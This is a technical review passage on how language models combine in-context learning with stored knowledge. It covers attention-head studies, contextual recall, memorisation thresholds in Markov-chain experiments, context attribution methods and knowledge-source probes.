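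Task learning may itself depend on memory. Pan and colleagues point out that a model might learn a mapping to numbers by relating the demonstrations to a concept from training, which would be an advanced form of recognition. An experiment by Gao and Gao supports this. Their models never learned to label words by a feature such as the third letter, however many demonstrations they were given, and had no linear representation of such features at the end of the prompt. When the researchers wrote the missing class signal into the residual stream at the labels, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%. The models could attach a new label only to a distinction they already represented. Even with labels like "foo" and "bar", the context part relies on what the weights store about the inputs.

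Gao and Gao also used checkpoints of the OLMo-2 language models to track the order in which these abilities develop. Copying a repeated label appeared first, and matching demonstrations by class appeared last. The model with 1 billion parameters never developed the heads that do the matching, which fits the finding that small models are poor at task learning. Size can't be the only factor, because they found these heads in a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters.

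### Separate heads for recognition and learning

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for the two abilities in different attention heads. They scored each head by its output $a$ at the last position:

$$\text{recognition} = \|Pa\|, \qquad \text{learning} = \frac{\text{average of } a \cdot (w_{y^*} - w_{y'}) \text{ over wrong labels } y'}{\|Pa\|}$$

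Here $w_y$ is the unembedding vector of label $y$, $y^*$ is the correct label, and $P$ projects the output onto the space spanned by the labels' unembedding vectors. Suppose there are two labels with perpendicular unembedding vectors of length 1. A head that adds 3 to both logits has a recognition score of 4.2 and a learning score of 0. A head that adds 1 to the correct label's logit and subtracts 1 from the wrong one's scores 1.4 on both.

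In tests of Llama 3 8B on seven datasets with natural labels, removing the top 3% of recognition heads cut the share of answers that were one of the task's labels, right or wrong, from almost 100% to about 20%. Removing the top 3% of learning heads cut this share by only about 10 percentage points but lowered accuracy by about 30 points, because the model still usually answered with a label but more often chose the wrong one.

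Yang and colleagues then scrambled the letters of the demonstration texts, which left no mapping to learn. Removing the learning heads now had little effect, while removing the recognition heads was still very damaging. When they replaced the labels with arbitrary tokens, removing the recognition heads had little effect. They had expected this because the set of labels had changed. But the model still had to find out which tokens were the new labels, so other components must have identified them. The recognition heads may therefore be specific to certain label words.

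These two groups of heads don't separate the use of context from the use of memory. The recognition heads attend to the labels in the demonstrations, but they help the model use what it already knows. The learning heads attend mostly to the query. With natural labels, a head could respond to "I like this movie" by raising the logit for "positive" without using any demonstration, and its learning score would still be high. Removing the learning heads also hurt accuracy with arbitrary labels, so they do more than recall the usual label, although a model needs the meaning of the query whichever labels it uses.

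Induction heads resembled recognition heads. The top 10% of induction heads corresponded to roughly the top 20% of recognition heads, but only to the top half of learning heads. Induction heads seem to raise the logits of all the labels in the prompt more than they pick out the correct one. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose outputs encode the task as a whole, in 12 language models. They found that answering from a few demonstrations depended mainly on the function vector heads, especially in larger models, and that many of these had been induction heads earlier in training. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) report in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that recognition and learning compete during training, and that ICL is worse where the competition is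 stronger.

Yang and colleagues also recorded the recognition heads' outputs on prompts with demonstrations and added them to the residual stream on prompts without demonstrations. This raised accuracy to about the level the model reached with demonstrations, so much of what it needed for these tasks was apparently already in the weights. Subtracting the model's output without demonstrations from its output with them, as in context-aware decoding, would still attribute the whole improvement to context.

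### Examples that select a stored fact

*Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2026) studies prompts whose answer does not appear among the demonstrations, so the model cannot copy it as it could in a sentiment task. One such prompt is "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon,". Nothing in it names the relation, but the model should answer Greece. If the examples had given years of construction instead, it should answer with a year.

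A small two-layer transformer learned facts about 256 invented subjects, each with eight attributes. In its training sequences, filler tokens before each attribute indicated the attribute's type, as a phrase like "is located in" would. When prompts contained only pairs of subjects and attributes, the model's accuracy was close to zero. After fine-tuning on such pairs for half of the subjects, it also answered correctly for the other half. Since the fine-tuning pairs did not include facts about those subjects, the model must have learned a new way to retrieve facts it had stored earlier. Before fine-tuning, a test that used only example pairs would have detected almost none of the stored facts.

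As in the earlier example of countries and capitals, a sum could still work here, but the context part would have to do more than copy labels. It would have to raise the logits of countries that don't appear in the prompt, and the list of those countries comes from the weights.

No such sum works when two relations have the same kind of answer. Suppose the demonstrations pair scientists with their countries of birth, and the query is Einstein, who was born in Germany and died in the United States. Let $c$ be the number of nats by which these demonstrations favour Germany over the United States, $c'$ the same quantity for demonstrations of countries of death, and $m$ the memory part for Einstein. The correct answers require

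$$c + m > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad c' + m < 0, \quad\text{so}\quad c > c'$$

Now take someone born in the United States who died in Germany, with memory part $n$. The correct answers require

$$c + n < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad c' + n > 0, \quad\text{so}\quad c < c'$$

If the context part depends only on the demonstrations and the memory part only on the query, no choice of values gets all four answers right. The demonstrations have to change which stored association the model uses, which is an interaction between the demonstrations and the query.

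### Memory that needs its answer in the prompt

In the two-layer network that Singh and colleagues studied in 2025, another strategy replaced ICL. The network used memorised pairings only to choose between labels in the prompt, so they named the strategy "context-constrained in-weights learning". Their task had 12,800 character classes, made by rotating and mirroring Omniglot characters. Each prompt contained two demonstrations, one of them from the query's class.

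They needed four tests to identify this strategy. The table gives the expected result for a network that uses only one strategy.

| Test | ICL | Context-constrained memory | Memory alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| New labels, 0 and 1 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Correct label absent from the prompt | Chance | Chance | 100% |
| Correct label present, next to the wrong character | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Exchanged labels, share of answers that follow the prompt | 100% | 0% | 0% |

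Only the middle column fits both of the results from the end of training. The network scored 98.7% when the correct label was next to the wrong character, and barely above chance when that label was absent.

To see how the network did this, the researchers fixed how a second-layer head divided its attention between the two labels. The network chose a label more often when the head gave it more attention. Suppose a head adds 5 nats to a label that receives all its attention. If the memorised pairing directs 0.9 of the attention to label 31 and 0.1 to label 58, label 31 leads by 4 nats. Without the pairing, the head would attend to both labels equally and neither would lead. If label 31 were not in the prompt, the head could not copy it.

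Neither the pairing nor the label contributes anything alone, so all 4 nats come from their interaction. This violates the assumption that the memory part reads only the query. A context part that copies labels from matching demonstrations can't explain the result either, because the network copies the correct label even when it is next to the wrong character.

The shared parts of the network help explain why it uses two layers for context-constrained memory, which a one-layer network can learn. The two-layer network's accuracy dropped from 98.7% to 57.5% when the researchers removed the first layer's influence on where the second layer's heads could find a match (their keys), and to 59.3% when they removed its influence on what those heads copied (their values). Induction heads need the same two connections.

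This overlap is not just left over from an earlier period of ICL. Singh and colleagues trained another network on data that only context-constrained memory could solve, and used its second layer in a network that had to learn in context. Second layers taken after about 10 million to 32 million training sequences made ICL possible. Earlier and later ones did not, the later ones presumably because they had become too specialised.

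Their mathematical model expresses both the sharing and the competition in one loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \big(\|a^* \otimes b^* \otimes c^* - a \otimes b \otimes c\|^2 + \mu\big)\,\|d^* \otimes b^* \otimes c^* - d \otimes b \otimes c\|^2 + \alpha\,\|a \otimes d\|^2$$

The starred vectors are the target values. ICL needs $a$, $b$ and $c$, while context-constrained memory needs $d$, $b$ and $c$, so learning either one also trains the shared parts $b$ and $c$. The last term penalises keeping both $a$ and $d$. In the simulation, $d$ had 160 entries and $a$ only 20, which made memory slower to learn. Because the two error terms multiply, perfect memory brings the loss to zero, but perfect ICL leaves the memory error multiplied by $\mu$. If $\mu$ is zero, the two strategies are equally good in the long run and the one learned faster stays.

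Because of this model, the researchers trained on identical drawings of the query and its demonstration, which made ICL last. This change corresponds to $\mu = 0$, because matching becomes as reliable as using a memorised label. Each character still had twenty drawings across the training data, so memorisation was no easier than before. ICL also showed no sign of decline in a 12-layer transformer with MLPs trained this way.

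### Choosing among stored processes

Gibson and colleagues found a form of memory in which the prompt identifies a whole stored process. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from $K$ Markov chains with ten states and compared the outputs with two generalising and two memorising predictors, which correspond to the inference and retrieval algorithms of Park and colleagues. A memorising predictor gives the next state the probability

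$$p(\text{next} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} P(k \mid \text{prompt})\; T_k(\text{next} \mid \text{current})$$

where $T_k$ contains the stored transition probabilities of chain $k$. Suppose there are two equally common chains. After state A, one moves to B with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. If the prompt is neutral between them, B has a probability of 0.5. If the prompt favours the first chain by 3 nats, B's probability is $0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.1 \approx 0.86$, and if it favours the second by as much, B's probability is 0.14. The same stored numbers and the same current state support opposite predictions, so we can't assign the weights a fixed logit for B.

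The circuit that does this has three stages:

$$\varphi = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i), \qquad \hat p = \psi(s_n, \varphi)$$

The first attention layer and MLP turn each pair of neighbouring states into a vector $\lambda$. The second attention layer averages these vectors into $\varphi$, a "task vector" that identifies the chain. The last MLP, $\psi$, combines $\varphi$ with the current state $s_n$ to produce the prediction.

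The first MLP matters because $\lambda$ has to be nonlinear. The sequences ABABABAB and AABBAABB contain A and B equally often, but A never follows A in the first. If $\lambda$ were a vector for one state plus a vector for the other, its average would depend only on how often each state occurred, so it would be almost the same for both sequences.

To test the role of $\varphi$, the researchers ran the network on a sequence from one chain and replaced its task vector with one from another chain. The network then predicted according to the other chain. They could also decode the chain's probable identity from $\varphi$ better than they could decode its transition statistics. The last MLP therefore supplies the stored probabilities, and the prompt determines which ones. Direct logit attribution would credit that MLP with the prediction, even though changing the task vector can change the prediction.

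This circuit breaks both the assumption of query-only memory and that of additivity.

### Learning speed and capacity

Nguyen and Reddy had argued that whether a network learns to memorise or to copy depends on which it learns faster. Gibson and colleagues found two thresholds in the number of chains, and learning speed explains only the lower one.

At about 94 chains, networks switched from memorising first to generalising first. Near this threshold, some training runs formed an induction head fairly early, while the others had not formed one after 50,000 steps. The researchers explain this with a gated mixture of two circuits, which assign probabilities $p_a$ and $p_b$ to the correct next state. The mixture's probability is $\vartheta p_a + (1-\vartheta)p_b$, and training changes the gate $\vartheta$ in the direction of $p_a - p_b$, which gives more weight to the circuit that is currently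 better. The gradient reaching each circuit is also proportional to its weight in the mixture, so a circuit that falls behind learns even more slowly, even if it would eventually be the better one.

They tested this explanation by changing the learning speeds directly. Slowing the learning of the induction head, without changing what the network could compute, roughly doubled the threshold. The threshold rose about tenfold when they sped up memorisation by giving the last MLP the identity of the chain that had produced each sequence. These interventions are stronger evidence for a race between the two processes than Nguyen and Reddy's match between predicted and measured thresholds.

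The upper threshold, above which Gibson and colleagues expect networks to keep generalising, is about 7,000 chains and seems to depend on capacity. They extrapolated this number because the loss was still falling slowly when training ended. A separate estimate, based on the share of chains the networks had memorised, was about 5,000.

In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, the memorisation limit grew roughly exponentially with the size of the task vector, until the vector was large enough to hold all the transition probabilities. Removing one hidden layer from the last MLP lowered the limit by a factor of ten, while adding a layer to the first MLP hardly changed it. Turning a chain's identity into the right probabilities is apparently harder than identifying the chain. The model thus first adopts whichever strategy it learns faster, and its capacity determines whether memorisation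 can later replace generalisation.

### Text that repeats what the model knows

When a prompt repeats a known fact, deleting the repeated text may change almost nothing. Suppose the passage alone gives the right answer a margin of 6 nats, memory alone also gives 6, and both together give 6.2. Deleting either one lowers the margin by only 0.2 nats. If we measure contributions by removal, neither source seems to matter, although the answer depends on having at least one.

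Trinh and colleagues investigated how this affects context attribution, which scores each passage in a prompt by how much it contributes to the answer. They tested four methods:

- ContextCite removes random sets of passages and fits a linear model to the changes in the answer's probability.
- AttriBoT approximates the effect of removing one passage at a time.
- TracLLM combines this kind of removal with a search for the most important passages.
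- TokenShapley combines Shapley-style values with a search for similar stored examples.

One study used a question-answering dataset whose sources were known. Each question came with six passages, three from text used for fine-tuning and three from held-out text. The study compared three base models (8 to 32 billion parameters) with their fine-tuned copies. Any fact that a fine-tuned copy could recall but its base model could not had to come from the fine-tuning.

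Fine-tuning changed which passages the methods ranked highest. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement between the base and fine-tuned models was only 0.34 to 0.56. The three methods that measure changes in the answer's probability mostly gave lower scores after fine-tuning. Scores from TokenShapley, which uses the model's internal vectors, changed only slightly.

A lower score correctly indicates that deleting the passage would have little effect, but it can be a mistake if we use it to judge whether the passage supports the answer. Trinh and colleagues are concerned with support, because a system that discards low-scoring passages could lose the evidence a reader needs to check the answer.

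Passages can also repeat one another. In one test on the 32-billion-parameter base model, the three passages that TracLLM ranked highest raised accuracy as much as the full set did. Removing those three eliminated only 44% of that gain, because the other passages contained much of the same information.

Shapley values can divide credit between sources that repeat each other. In the 6.2-nat example, they would give the passage and the memory 3.1 nats each. But that calculation needs the model's output without the memory. A method that only adds and removes passages leaves the weights in place in every combination, so it can't assign the weights a share of the credit.

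Trinh and colleagues also adapted the four methods to label each passage as new to the model or already in its weights. They treated a relatively low score as a sign that the weights already contained the information. Half of the passages belonged to each category, so guessing would be right half the time. The best result was 0.52, and all the others were close to 0.5.

This test was especially hard for removal-based methods. It included only questions that the fine-tuned model could answer without any passages, so removing a passage might have little effect whether or not it was in the fine-tuning data. The labels also record only whether a passage was in that data, not whether a given answer came from the model's weights or from the passage. Still, the result shows that a removal score can't reliably identify what a model's weights already store.

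### Probes for the source of an answer

A model's internal vectors may contain better evidence of an answer's source. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained probes to classify answers as coming from the prompt or from memory. They first checked whether a model could name a person, place or other entity without the Wikipedia passage that mentioned it. If it could, they removed the name from the passage, so the model had to use memory. If it couldn't, they left the name in, so the model had to use the passage. Since only one source was available each time, they knew the correct classification without needing prompts that contradict the model's memory.

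On three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the best probes scored up to 0.96 on a measure that averages performance on the two classes and has a maximum of 1. Classifiers that used only the text scored 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording gave away some of the answers but not most of them. Without further training, a linear probe was also at least 92% accurate on two other datasets. One of these always had a relevant passage and the other never did, so a probe could have done well just by detecting a passage. Brink and colleagues ran three controls on this and similar shortcuts:

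| Prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| Known fact with an unrelated passage | The probe chose memory for 92% of answers |
| Known fact with an unrelated passage that contains the answer | The linear probe scored 0.72 and a nonlinear one 0.54, close to chance |
| Known fact with a passage that states it | The probe chose the prompt for 87% of answers |

The first result rules out a probe that only detects a passage. The second suggests that the probes, especially the nonlinear one, rely partly on whether the answer appears in the prompt. The third shows that the linear probe doesn't simply detect whether the model knows the fact. The correct classification in that case is unknown, though, because both sources were available. Brink and colleagues conclude that the models mostly used the passage, but the probe's training data included no answers with two available sources.

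It is easier to name the dominant source than to divide a logit. Suppose context alone would contribute 4 nats and memory alone 1, but together they give 3, so the interaction is −2. The division depends on who gets the interaction:

| Interaction assigned to | Context part | Memory part |
|---|---|---|
| Context | 2 | 1 |
| Memory | 4 | −1 |
| Both equally | 3 | 0 |

Context is dominant in every row, so a classifier can be right without a rule for how to treat the interaction. It also doesn't need to measure how much each source contributed. If a probe gives "prompt" a probability of 0.9, that number is its confidence in the category, not the share of the margin that the prompt supplied. A classifier can learn from examples with a single source, while a method that divides logits would need examples of mixed answers with known shares.

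This advantage disappears when the two sources are equally strong. If the passage and memory each give 6 nats alone and 6.2 together, neither is dominant, but the probe still has to select one.
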